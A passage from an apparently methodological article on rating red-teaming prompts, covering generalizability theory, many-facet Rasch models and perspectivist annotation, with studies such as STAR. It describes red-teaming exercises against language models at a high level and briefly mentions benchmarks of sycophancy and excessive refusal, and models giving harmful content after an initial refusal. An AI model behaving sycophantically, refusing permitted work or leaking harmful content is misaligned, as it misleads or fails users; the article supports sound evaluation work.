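| Design | Interaction 0.30, noise 0.20 | Interaction 0.05, noise 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, once each | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Three raters, twice each | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Six raters, once each | 0.83 | 0.83 |

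When most of the residual is noise, having three experts read everything twice is almost as good as finding three more. A second reading helps much less when most of the residual is opinion, because the experts mainly repeat their opinions. Shorter sessions may reduce noise, while a stable difference of opinion may require a clearer rubric, or may be a legitimate disagreement that the team should keep.

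However, a rater's agreement with their own earlier scores is a poor guide to reliability. With an interaction of 0.30 and noise of 0.20, the expected correlation between one rater's two sets of scores is (0.40 + 0.30)/(0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20), or 0.78. The reliability of one rater's scores is only 0.44 when another rater would have been equally acceptable. Brennan explains that a same-rater correlation counts the rater's personal opinions as part of what the scores are meant to measure. This is why repeated runs of one language model agreed so closely in Kishore's simulation.

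### Adding the criterion

If the same raters score the same prompts for realism, technique fidelity and fluency, the criterion becomes a third source of variation (Brennan would count it as the second facet), and there are now seven components. The right-hand column adapts the formulas in Brennan's module, where n(c) is the number of criteria.

| Component | What it reflects | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
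| Prompt, σ²(p) | Some prompts are better on the whole | [MS(p) − MS(pr) − MS(pc) + MS(prc)] / n(r)n(c) |
| Rater, σ²(r) | Some raters are stricter on the whole | [MS(r) − MS(pr) − MS(rc) + MS(prc)] / n(p)n(c) |
| Criterion, σ²(c) | Scores run higher on some criteria | [MS(c) − MS(pc) − MS(rc) + MS(prc)] / n(p)n(r) |
| Prompt × rater, σ²(pr) | A rater favours certain prompts on every criterion | [MS(pr) − MS(prc)] / n(c) |
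| Prompt × criterion, σ²(pc) | A prompt is, say, fluent but unrealistic | [MS(pc) − MS(prc)] / n(r) |
| Rater × criterion, σ²(rc) | A rater is strict about fluency but lenient about realism | [MS(rc) − MS(prc)] / n(p) |
| Prompt × rater × criterion, plus noise, σ²(prc,e) | Everything else | MS(prc) |

Generalizability theory can show how much of the disagreement between raters carries over from one criterion to the next, which separate coefficients for each criterion would not. A large rater component suggests that some raters are stricter than others on every criterion, so adjusting each rater's scores by a fixed amount would help. That single adjustment would not be enough if the rater-by-criterion component is large, which suggests that raters interpret particular parts of the rubric differently.

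A team would accept other raters, but it wants realism, technique fidelity and fluency in particular, and did not pick these criteria from a larger pool. Brennan calls a facet like the criteria fixed. If the team averages the three scores, the prompt-by-criterion component counts as part of the real differences between prompts instead of as error, though whether the team should average them is a separate question. Shavelson and Webb suggest reporting the results for each condition of a fixed facet as well as for the average. They cite a study of teachers observed in reading and mathematics lessons, where averaging may have distorted the results because teachers behave quite differently in the two subjects.

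With several facets, the D-study also shows which one would be most useful to sample more. Brennan analyzes a California science assessment in which students carried out five practical tasks and three raters scored each one. Dependability was .70 with these 15 scores per student, but it would be .80 with ten tasks and one rater, which gives only ten scores. Adding a task helped much more than adding a rater because students did well on some tasks and badly on others, while the raters hardly differed. Similarly, when a team compares prompt generators instead of single prompts, prompts become a facet, and rating more of them may improve dependability more than adding a third rater for each.

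The number of variance components grows quickly as facets are added. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, estimates 15 components from 14,400 scores, and the depression study estimates 31. Language would be an obvious facet to add to a prompt review, if some raters work in more than one language.

### A warning about small studies

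*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to AI safety tests. The objects of measurement were AI models, not prompts, and there was no panel of expert raters. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks (covering social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy), both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. One question was whether a single average safety score would rank the models the same way with other benchmarks and scaffolds.

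One model lacked usable results on one benchmark, so the main G-study covered five models, four scaffold conditions and four benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251. Gringras repeatedly resampled the models to get a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.879, so the average score could be useless for ranking models or very reliable. The estimate also depended heavily on the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with REML and all six models, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

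The huge number of evaluations made each model's score on each benchmark fairly precise, but it did not increase the number of models or benchmarks. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the total variance, so the models' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark, and the study used only four. A D-study predicted a coefficient of 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, but that prediction relies on the same uncertain variance components as the 0.251 coefficient, so it is no more certain. Gringras concludes that the results do not support using a single safety score in deployment decisions.

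Shavelson and Webb anticipated this weakness, and call the estimation of variance components the theory's Achilles heel. They report Smith's simulations of two-facet designs, in which stable estimates of the facets' own components required at least eight levels of each facet. The component for the objects of measurement had large errors with fewer than 800 observations.

A prompt review usually has many prompts and very few raters. In the invented study of 100 prompts and three raters, a standard calculation that assumes normally distributed effects gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.56 for the prompt component. For the rater component of 0.10, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 4, the largest variance that a five-point scale allows. Three raters are far too few to estimate precisely how much severity varies among raters in general. This uncertainty affects the dependability coefficient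 but not the generalizability coefficient, which leaves severity out.

Spreading the ratings differently would give a more precise estimate of the rater component. If eight raters each scored 25 prompts, the team would collect 200 ratings instead of 300, and the interval for that component would narrow to about 0.03 to 0.48. The prompt component would be less certain, at roughly 0.14 to 0.66, and it may be impossible to find eight qualified specialists in one language. When the object of measurement is the language, a review of five languages has as few objects as Gringras had models, however many prompts it includes.

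### Ordinal scores and random sampling

One common objection is that calculating averages and variances treats the steps between ordered categories as equal, when the improvement in fluency from a 2 to a 3 may be larger than from a 4 to a 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible when a scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. The five-point fluency scales may qualify, but Lu and colleagues' three-point scale for realism and Xu and colleagues' true-or-false question about attack style do not.

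For shorter or uneven scales, the analyst can use a latent threshold model. It assumes that each prompt has an underlying quality on a continuous scale and that a rater gives a 4 instead of a 3 when the perceived quality passes a threshold. A rater who almost never gives a 5 has a high top threshold. The analyst estimates the same kinds of components on the underlying scale. This takes more work and more data, and thresholds for rarely used scores are hard to estimate. Researchers in the Rasch tradition go further and object to treating raw scores as measurements at all. For a five-point scale, it is sensible to run both analyses and check whether they give the same number of raters needed.

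The other objection is that the theory assumes random sampling, which almost never happens. Jane Loevinger argued in 1965 that test developers choose their items by expert judgment, and that nobody can draw a random sample from a population without some way to list its members. Raters aren't randomly sampled either, since a team takes the specialists it can find. Brennan concedes that the assumption is seldom if ever literally true but defends it as a "useful idealization".

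Shavelson and Webb offer a better reply, based on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. The raters need not be a random sample as long as the team has no reason to expect that swapping them for other acceptable raters would systematically change the results. This condition is easy to meet for prompts when a team samples them at random, as TELUS Digital largely did, but much harder to meet for raters. Three Italian specialists who work for the same company and trained on the same examples may be interchangeable with their colleagues, but not with independent red-teamers. In that case, a coefficient of 0.71 applies only to that company's reviewers. To find out whether it holds more widely, the team would have to include some raters from elsewhere.

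## The case for the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity and adjusts the scores for it. A generalizability study shows how much raters vary in severity but does not adjust the scores, so a prompt that happened to get a strict specialist keeps its low score.

John Michael Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model in 1989. It extends Georg Rasch's 1960 model, which covered tests with right and wrong answers and had two facets, the people and the test items. Linacre's model can include more facets, such as raters and criteria. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of examiners in a British medical examination, compares this change to moving from simple regression, with one explanatory variable, to multiple regression, with several.

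### The equation

For prompt p, criterion c and rater r, the model is

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ(p) − δ(c) − s(r) − τ(k).

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives a score of k. The left side is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater gives a k and not the score just below it. On the right,

- θ(p) is the quality of the prompt
- δ(c) is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if good marks on it are hard to get
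- s(r) is the severity of the rater
- τ(k) is the threshold between k − 1 and k, the point at which an average rater is equally likely to give either score on an average criterion.

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. A difference of one logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. If one rater is a logit stricter than another, the stricter rater's odds of giving a prompt a 4 rather than a 3 are 37% of the other's, as are the odds of giving a 5 rather than a 4. The model also meets the objection that averages treat the steps of a rating scale as equal, because the analyst estimates the distances between thresholds from the ratings.

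Quality and severity can't be observed directly, so the software starts with rough estimates and improves them. It compares each rater's total score with the total the model predicts for the prompts they rated, and raises the severity estimate if the actual total is lower. It adjusts the estimates for prompts and criteria in the same way, and repeats the process until the actual and predicted totals match. The final estimates are the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Raters don't need to rate every prompt, because the software uses only the ratings that exist.

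When a prompt gets the top score of 5 from every rater on every criterion, the model has no finite estimate of its quality, because a higher estimate always fits slightly better. The software has to substitute a conventional value, or the analyst can use a prior distribution. This could affect most of the prompts in a batch from a good generator.

The ratings also don't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding one logit to every prompt's quality and to every rater's severity leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Thomas Eckes's chapter *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) sets the average severity of the raters and the average difficulty of the criteria to zero, and makes the thresholds sum to zero. A rater with a severity of 0 is then average for that panel, which is not necessarily the right standard.

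### A worked case

Suppose a prompt has a quality of 1.0 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and its four thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A strict rater has a severity of 0.5, so quality minus difficulty minus severity is 0.5. Subtracting each threshold from 0.5 gives log-odds of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four steps up the scale.

To turn these into probabilities, give a score of 1 a weight of 1. The weight of each higher score is the previous weight multiplied by e to the power of that step's log-odds. The weights for scores of 1 to 5 are therefore 1, e² (7.39), e³ (20.09), e³ again, and e² again. They add up to 55.95, and dividing each by this total gives its probability. The expected rating is

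(1 × 1 + 2 × 7.39 + 3 × 20.09 + 4 × 20.09 + 5 × 7.39) / 55.95 = 3.46.

The same calculation for an average rater and a lenient one gives:

| Score | Lenient rater (−0.5) | Average rater (0) | Strict rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 42.4% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| Expected rating | 4.22 | 3.87 | 3.46 |

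If the team discards any prompt rated below 4, this prompt has an 83% chance of being kept when the lenient rater scores it and a 49% chance when the strict one does. Their expected ratings for it differ by 0.76 of a point. For an excellent prompt with a quality of 4, their expected ratings are 4.95 and 4.87, a difference of only 0.08, because there is little room left at the top of the scale. Adding a fixed number of points to the strict rater's ratings would therefore correct some too much and others too little.

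### Fair averages

Logits mean little to most readers, so analysts usually convert the results back to the original rating scale. A prompt's fair average is the rating that a panel member of average severity would be expected to give it. In the worked case, the raw average over many ratings would be 3.46 for a prompt read by strict raters and 4.22 for another read by lenient raters, but both prompts would have a fair average of 3.87.

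The Council of Europe chapter shows how much differences in rater severity can matter in an exam. Eighteen raters used a four-level scale to score learners' German essays on three criteria, and two raters normally read each essay. Despite extensive training, the raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. One learner, whose essay was scored by the two strictest raters, got an average of 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The fair average was 4.84, or level 5. Using fair averages would have changed the level of 53 learners (17.3% of the total), moving 41 down and 12 up.

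Eckes treats these as misclassifications that the analysis prevented. This is correct only if the panel's average standard is right, because a fair average cannot show that all the raters are too lenient. The chapter recommends using benchmark ratings when there is reason to suspect this. For prompts, the benchmarks could be a trusted group's existing scores for a few dozen examples.

The ratings behind a fair average also limit its precision. With six marks per essay, most of the learners listed in the chapter had a standard error of about 0.8 logits. In the worked case, three independent ratings of the prompt would give a standard error of about 0.66 logits, which is larger than the model's 0.5-logit correction for the strict rater. The prompt therefore still needs several raters, even after the model corrects for severity.

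The correction works only when shared prompts or raters connect the panel, so it can't by itself put separate language panels on one scale.

### Checking individual raters

Subtracting a rater's severity makes sense only if the rater is about equally strict throughout. Fit statistics check this by comparing each mark with the one the model predicts. If x is the actual mark, e the expected mark and w the variance that the model predicts around it, the standardized residual is

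z = (x − e) / √w.

For the average rater in the worked case, the expected mark e is 3.87 and its variance w is 0.77. A mark of 4 gives a standardized residual of 0.1, while a mark of 2 gives −2.1. Analysts commonly treat residuals above 2 or below −2 as unexpected.

The outfit statistic is the average of z² over all of a rater's marks. The infit statistic is the sum of (x − e)² divided by the sum of w. Both should be close to 1. Higher values mean the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean the marks vary too little. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, while others prefer about 0.7 to 1.3.

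Infit and outfit can differ sharply. Suppose a rater gives 49 marks that vary as the model predicts, each with a variance of 0.77, and then gives a 3 to an excellent prompt with an expected mark of 4.95. Outfit rises to about 2.55 because a 3 is extremely unlikely for that prompt, but infit rises only to 1.10. High outfit without high infit may therefore come from one slip, and looking up the mark is more useful than retraining the rater. High infit suggests a more general problem.

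A strict rater can fit the model well. In the Council of Europe data, the strictest rater had an infit of 0.93, within a range of 0.75 to 1.39 across the 18 raters. In *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments*, Eckes likewise found that raters differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. Low infit values also need attention, since they can occur when a rater gives nearly everything a 4, when a rater lets one impression decide all three criteria, or when two raters confer.

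Separation reliability is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that is not due to measurement error:

(observed variance − average error variance) / observed variance.

A high separation reliability is good for prompts because it means the ratings distinguish better prompts from worse ones, but for raters it means that they differ in severity. Eckes reports a rater separation reliability of .98, which someone used to agreement coefficients could easily mistake for excellent agreement. The two strictest raters in that panel agreed closely with each other, but only because they were similarly strict.

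A high separation reliability doesn't show that the differences between raters are large, either. If severities have a true standard deviation of 0.10 logits and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the separation reliability is 0.80. Yet a difference of 0.10 logits in severity would change the expected rating in the worked case by only 0.08 of a point. The range of severities is a better guide to whether the raters' differences matter.

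A rater's severity may also vary by criterion, so analysts can subtract a further term, called a bias term, for each combination of rater and criterion. Suppose the average rater in the worked case has a bias term of 0.5 for realism and −0.5 for fluency. If both criteria have a difficulty of 0, the rater's expected marks for the same prompt are 3.46 for realism and 4.22 for fluency, even though the rater's overall severity is average. In the TestDaF data, 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion had a bias term at least twice its standard error, compared with about three expected by chance. A trainer could show each of those raters which part of the rubric to revisit.

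### Checking the rating scale

The thresholds show how raters use the scores. In the worked case they rise in order, so each score is the most likely one somewhere on the scale. If the middle two were swapped, giving −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, a 3 would never be the most likely score. When quality minus difficulty minus severity is 0, for example, a 2 and a 4 would be equally likely, and both would be more likely than a 3.

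Such thresholds are called disordered. They may mean that the label for a 3 is unclear or that raters see no middle ground, as they might when a prompt either uses the named attack technique or doesn't. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring scores or rewrite the label. The Council of Europe chapter notes that the model does not require ordered thresholds, so disordered ones are a reason to examine the scale but do not violate the mathematics.

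In the basic model, all raters share one set of thresholds. An analyst can also estimate a separate set for each rater, which helps identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale. If an average rater's thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the prompt in the worked case has only a 6% chance of being rated 5, compared with 26% under the original thresholds. *VetScore* (2026) estimates separate thresholds to look for the causes of low agreement among annotators who rated the potential harm of claims about animal health.

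The drawback is that the model needs a much larger sample. Linacre advises at least 10 ratings at each score and 30 for each rater, prompt or other element. In Neuwinger and colleagues' check of multilingual safety prompts, only about 5% of the naturalness ratings were a 1 or a 2. At that rate, a rater would need to read about 200 prompts to give ten ratings of 1 or 2 combined. The 30-rating guideline is also hard to meet for a single prompt, which gets only nine ratings from three raters on three criteria.

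### Language models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the model to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. The objects of measurement were social media comments, not prompts, from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 human annotators labelled 50,070 comments. The corpus's ten questions serve as criteria, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide.

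Nine language models answered the same questions about 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human annotations. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human data, and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds. This technique, called anchoring, puts new raters on an existing scale.

In this study, a higher answer meant a more hateful comment, so a severe rater was one who was less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. Their severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

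Adjusting each model by its overall severity would not have made it equivalent to a human rater. Of the 90 bias terms, one for each pairing of model and question, 30 were statistically significant. Every model was more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than its overall severity predicted, and the models were generally less likely than predicted to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. About 65% of people thought that a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models.

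The order of the questions mattered too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, severity rose significantly for four of the nine models. Their odds of giving the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

In a separate analysis of 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did (rank correlation 0.916), so the choice of scale made little difference to which comments counted as more hateful. But the thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were badly disordered, even though Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was 0.758. This suggests that raters can agree well on a scale that does not work as intended. The evidence is not clear-cut, because alpha was only 0.547 for the genocide question, and the agreement figures come from the 70 comments while the thresholds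 come from the 5,990.

### A corrected ranking

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether correcting for rater effects changes a conclusion. It reanalyses a dataset that OpenAI released with its research on training models from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them versions of language models, but also including people and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

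Only 371 summaries had marks from two or more raters. Weighted kappa on those summaries ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for accuracy. Several raters gave mostly 7s, which lowers kappa, but individual raters also clearly differed. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe. Rater 10 also stayed near the middle of the scale.

In the raw averages, T5 scored highest of the language models, between the human summaries and the three-sentence baseline. A model trained on human-written summaries of the same kind of article came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After the Rasch correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human summaries. Severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of those two models.

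The correction changed the conclusion about which training method produces the best summaries, a question that matters to developers, but the new ranking may not be right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a model that included all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate one to each. Each model needs its own zero point. If a source had only strict raters and the analyst sets their average severity to zero, the model treats those raters as average and does not raise the source's score to compensate. To be fully comparable, the models would need to share the same severity values for the raters. The study also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality to show which ranking was more accurate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reasonably describe the study as a proof of concept.

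A prompt review could have the same problem. If a team compares several generators, it would be safer to mix prompts from all of them in each rater's batch and fit one model to all the ratings.

### The dispute with generalizability theory

Linacre writes in the manual for the Facets software that generalizability theory treats raters as "rating machines" that should all work in the same way, while a Rasch analysis treats them as independent experts who should reach similar overall verdicts but will disagree about details. Defenders of the Rasch model add that pressure to make raters interchangeable can harm validity. A team can raise agreement by having raters score realism with a checklist of surface features, but the scores may then not reflect what an experienced red-teamer would notice.

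The description is a little unfair to generalizability theory, which treats differences between raters as something to estimate and plan for. The two methods suit different decisions. A team deciding which of its 2,500 rated prompts to keep needs to know how severe each rater was. To decide how many people to hire for the next review, it needs to know how much raters vary in general and how much they disagree about particular prompts. The individual severities are of little use for that decision unless the same people come back.

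In the invented Italian study from the previous section, giving each prompt its own three raters lowered the coefficient for ranking from 0.71 to 0.67. Perfect correction for severity would raise it back to 0.71 but no further, because the residual remains. If the severity component were 0.50 instead of 0.10, correction would raise the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.71. The Rasch correction is therefore most useful when raters differ a lot in severity and read different prompts.

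Generalizability theory counts disagreement about particular prompts as error, but the basic Rasch model has no term for it and treats every mark as a separate piece of evidence. Nine marks from three raters on three criteria would give the prompt in the worked case a standard error of 0.38 logits if all the criteria had a difficulty of 0. But if a halo effect leads each rater to record the same opinion three times, there are only three separate pieces of evidence. The standard error should then be about 0.66, and the Rasch results would look more precise than they are.

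Statisticians normally look for a model that fits the data. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that Rasch analysts instead require the data to fit the model, and treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the questions, the raters or the idea behind the scale. The benefit is invariance, meaning that a prompt's measure does not depend on which raters read it. Eckes stresses that this holds only when the fit is good enough.

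Insisting that the data fit the model can mean recoding people's answers. The human hate-speech scale fitted better after the analysts merged the five possible answers to some questions into four, three or two. This may be sensible, but it discards distinctions that the annotators made. When raters are judging prompts, an analyst should be especially reluctant to remove one just because their scores don't fit, since that rater may be careless or may be the only one who knows how attackers write.

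*Validity of a new assessment rubric for a short-answer test* makes the case for using generalizability theory instead. Its researchers studied a clinical reasoning test for Canadian certification, and they chose the theory because they wanted to know how reproducible the test's scores were and which facets contributed error. They were interested in raters as a group, and they also considered the theory's assumptions looser. A team testing a new rubric is in much the same position.

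Researchers can also run both methods on the same ratings. *Construct validation of analytic rating scales* credits Bachman, Lynch and Mason (1995) and Lynch and McNamara (1998) with doing so for second-language tests. Li, Pan and Wang (2021), in *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, combined the methods to study 78 candidates for management jobs. Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023), in *Does Sparseness Matter?*, compared them in designs where only a few raters score each performance. These studies are about people's performances, but a team reviewing prompts can also use both methods, with variance components to plan the panel and Rasch estimates to adjust the scores and give each rater feedback.

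### Raters who differ in consistency

The basic Rasch model lets raters differ in severity but assumes that they are all equally consistent and that all the criteria separate good prompts from bad ones equally well. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that both assumptions may be unrealistic.

Generalized versions of the model multiply the right-hand side of the equation by a slope, which can differ between raters and criteria. A rater with a high slope responds strongly to differences in quality. Suppose two prompts have qualities of −1 and 1, and the thresholds are the same as in the worked case. A rater of average severity with a slope of 1 is expected to give them 2.13 and 3.87. A second rater, with the same severity but a slope of 0.5, is expected to give them 2.35 and 3.65. The second rater is no stricter or more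 lenient overall, but their marks are weaker evidence of which prompt is better, so a generalized model gives those marks less weight.

Mignemi and colleagues go further and let a rater be unusually harsh or lenient towards a particular case. Their model also allows for an effect of the previous case and for changes in how well a rater discriminates during a session. Both are plausible in a prompt review, because a crude attack might make the next prompt look more realistic than it is, and reviewers get tired. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* allows a rater's severity to change over time.

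Rasch analysts have two replies. First, slopes remove a valuable property of the basic model, which gives two prompts equal measures if the same raters score them on the same criteria and the totals are equal. With different slopes, a 5 from one rater and a 3 from another can give a different measure from a 3 and a 5, even if both raters are equally severe. That is harder to explain to anyone whose prompt the team has rejected. Second, fit statistics can already be used to identify inconsistent raters, so the team can talk to them or have someone else reread the prompts they scored.

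The number of ratings will often determine whether it is practical to estimate a separate slope for each rater. Three raters who each score 100 prompts on three criteria provide 300 marks apiece, which may be enough, but 20 prompts apiece would not be. For small panels, Mignemi and colleagues recommend giving each rater's parameters independent priors, since a few raters provide little information about raters in general. The plain model with an infit check is a reasonable starting point, and a generalized model is worth trying if the raters' infit values differ widely.

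Even with more data, a low slope would mean only that a rater's marks do not follow the quality scale that the panel's ratings jointly define. If two reviewers judge realism by how polished a prompt is and the third judges it by what attackers actually send, the third will probably get a low slope and count for less, even if that reviewer is right.

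## The case for keeping disagreement

Under all three approaches described so far, dissent can make the ratings look worse, even when it comes from the one reviewer who knows what attackers send. Researchers known as perspectivists object that the dissent may be the most useful part of the data. If raters differ because they know different things, averaging or correcting their scores discards that knowledge.

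*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is an early statement of this view. Aroyo and Welty asked online workers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two medical terms. Workers disagreed more on vague sentences than on clear ones, so the spread of answers indicated how clear a sentence was. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. For example, one set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as permanent. Annotators therefore had to label Monica Lewinsky as located in the nation's capital, even though the sentence said she came "here" to escape the chaos there, which suggests that she had left.

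Disagreement can also come from carelessness. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators and "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many opinions about each item but reduce them to one label. In strong perspectivism, they keep all the labels when they train and evaluate models.

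*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, argues that statistical models treat people as noisy sensors and wrongly count cultural differences as random error. In one study it cites, students labelling Twitter posts by vulnerable people in Chicago consistently saw less aggression than community members did. The review attributes the community members' stricter labels partly to a wish to protect their neighbours, so the gap may reflect values as well as knowledge. It also argues that clients manufacture some agreement by refusing to pay for unusual answers.

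### STAR

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind adapted this approach to red teaming. Their annotators judged a language model's behaviour in conversations, not the quality of the prompts.

Software assembled each red-teamer's instructions from a template. The instructions specified a rule for the model to break, a level of adversariality (low, medium or high) and a use case to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The red-teamer chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations this way, and 286 people annotated or arbitrated them. All participants lived in the United States.

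Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. When the attack targeted a demographic group, the annotators usually belonged to it. Medical professionals and fact-checkers handled the rules in their own fields. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then added a third rating and explained it. The team kept all three ratings.

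To test the matching, Weidinger and colleagues also had people outside the target group rate some of the conversations. For hate speech, in-group annotators judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for out-group annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the two rules combined, the paper's text gives 45% and 30%, but its tables show 38% or 39% for out-group annotators. Only 17% of these conversations had annotators from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations.

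The written explanations are better evidence that the two groups noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group annotators more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Krippendorff's alpha, which was .50 on the full scale, does not show these differences. But the explanations also revealed confusion about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule.

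Matching attackers to the group they targeted had less effect. The team expected people to write more realistic attacks on their own group, because they know the stereotypes that malicious users rely on. In-group attackers got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of conversations and out-group attackers in 29%, which is not a significant difference. Nobody rated the attacks for realism, so that expectation remains untested.

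Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked more closely at what lived experience contributes by recruiting 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice as graduates of universities outside Seoul. The participants turned their experiences of discrimination into attack strategies. The work gave them a sense of agency but also caused stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Because all 20 belonged to the stigmatised group, the study can't show whether outsiders would have found fewer faults.

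### What practitioners are unsure about

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, only three worked in industry, and all had a background in computer science. The interviews give a good idea of what experts might disagree about, but they can't show how often experts disagree.

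Some of the uncertainty came from law and culture. Two participants could not decide whether a model violates copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. One of them had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with their labels. A researcher working abroad struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed in his home country. Raters from the two countries could disagree about such a prompt and each be right about their own law.

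Other doubts concerned what counts as adversarial. A prompt might work on one model but not another, or succeed once and then fail. A response might open with a refusal and then give harmful content. One participant pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction that poses no real danger. Disagreement over these cases mainly reflects the lack of a definition, so a team can settle them by choosing one instead of preserving the disagreement. For example, it could decide that useless instructions don't count.

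Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that most participants had no specific criterion for choosing human evaluators, and that none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming language models. A panel recruited this way might agree on how realistic a prompt is only because all its members imagine the same kind of attacker.

### Which disagreements are legitimate?

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the researcher wants to see how these vary. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues advise choosing between the two in advance. A prompt review has three criteria, and the best choice is not the same for all three.

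The case for keeping disagreement is strongest for ratings of realism. Suppose a bank's fraud investigator and a moderator of a teenagers' forum rate the realism of a prompt full of slang and spelling mistakes. The investigator gives it a 2 because professional fraudsters write more carefully, and the moderator gives it a 5 because similar messages arrive every week. Both may be right about the attackers they know, but the average of 3.5 would not be accurate for either group.

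If realism means that some real attacker would plausibly send the prompt, the moderator's experience should settle the matter. One well-founded score of 5 can outweigh several 2s from people who have never met that kind of attacker. Always taking the highest score would be a mistake, though, because the most lenient rater would decide every result. It is better to ask raters which attacker they have in mind and what they base their judgment on, since two raters can also disagree when both are guessing.

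Some disagreement about **fluency** is legitimate, and some comes from raters' mistakes. A Spanish prompt that uses *ordenador* for "computer" reads naturally in Madrid, but a Mexican reader would expect *computadora*. Register matters too, since a message that suits a chat window may look careless in a business email. One of the practitioners recommended test prompts that switch languages within a sentence, which may seem natural to a bilingual reader but not to one who expects standard prose. But a wrong verb ending is usually wrong everywhere, so if only one of three native speakers marks it down, the other two probably missed it. Much of the legitimate disagreement would disappear if the rubric named the regional variety and register the prompt should imitate.

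Technique fidelity is best treated prescriptively, because raters can check the prompt against a definition of the technique. Suppose two raters disagree about a "role-play" prompt in which the user adopts a character but the assistant doesn't. Either the rubric doesn't cover this case and needs revising, or it does and one of the raters has made a mistake.

The definition needs to be detailed. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

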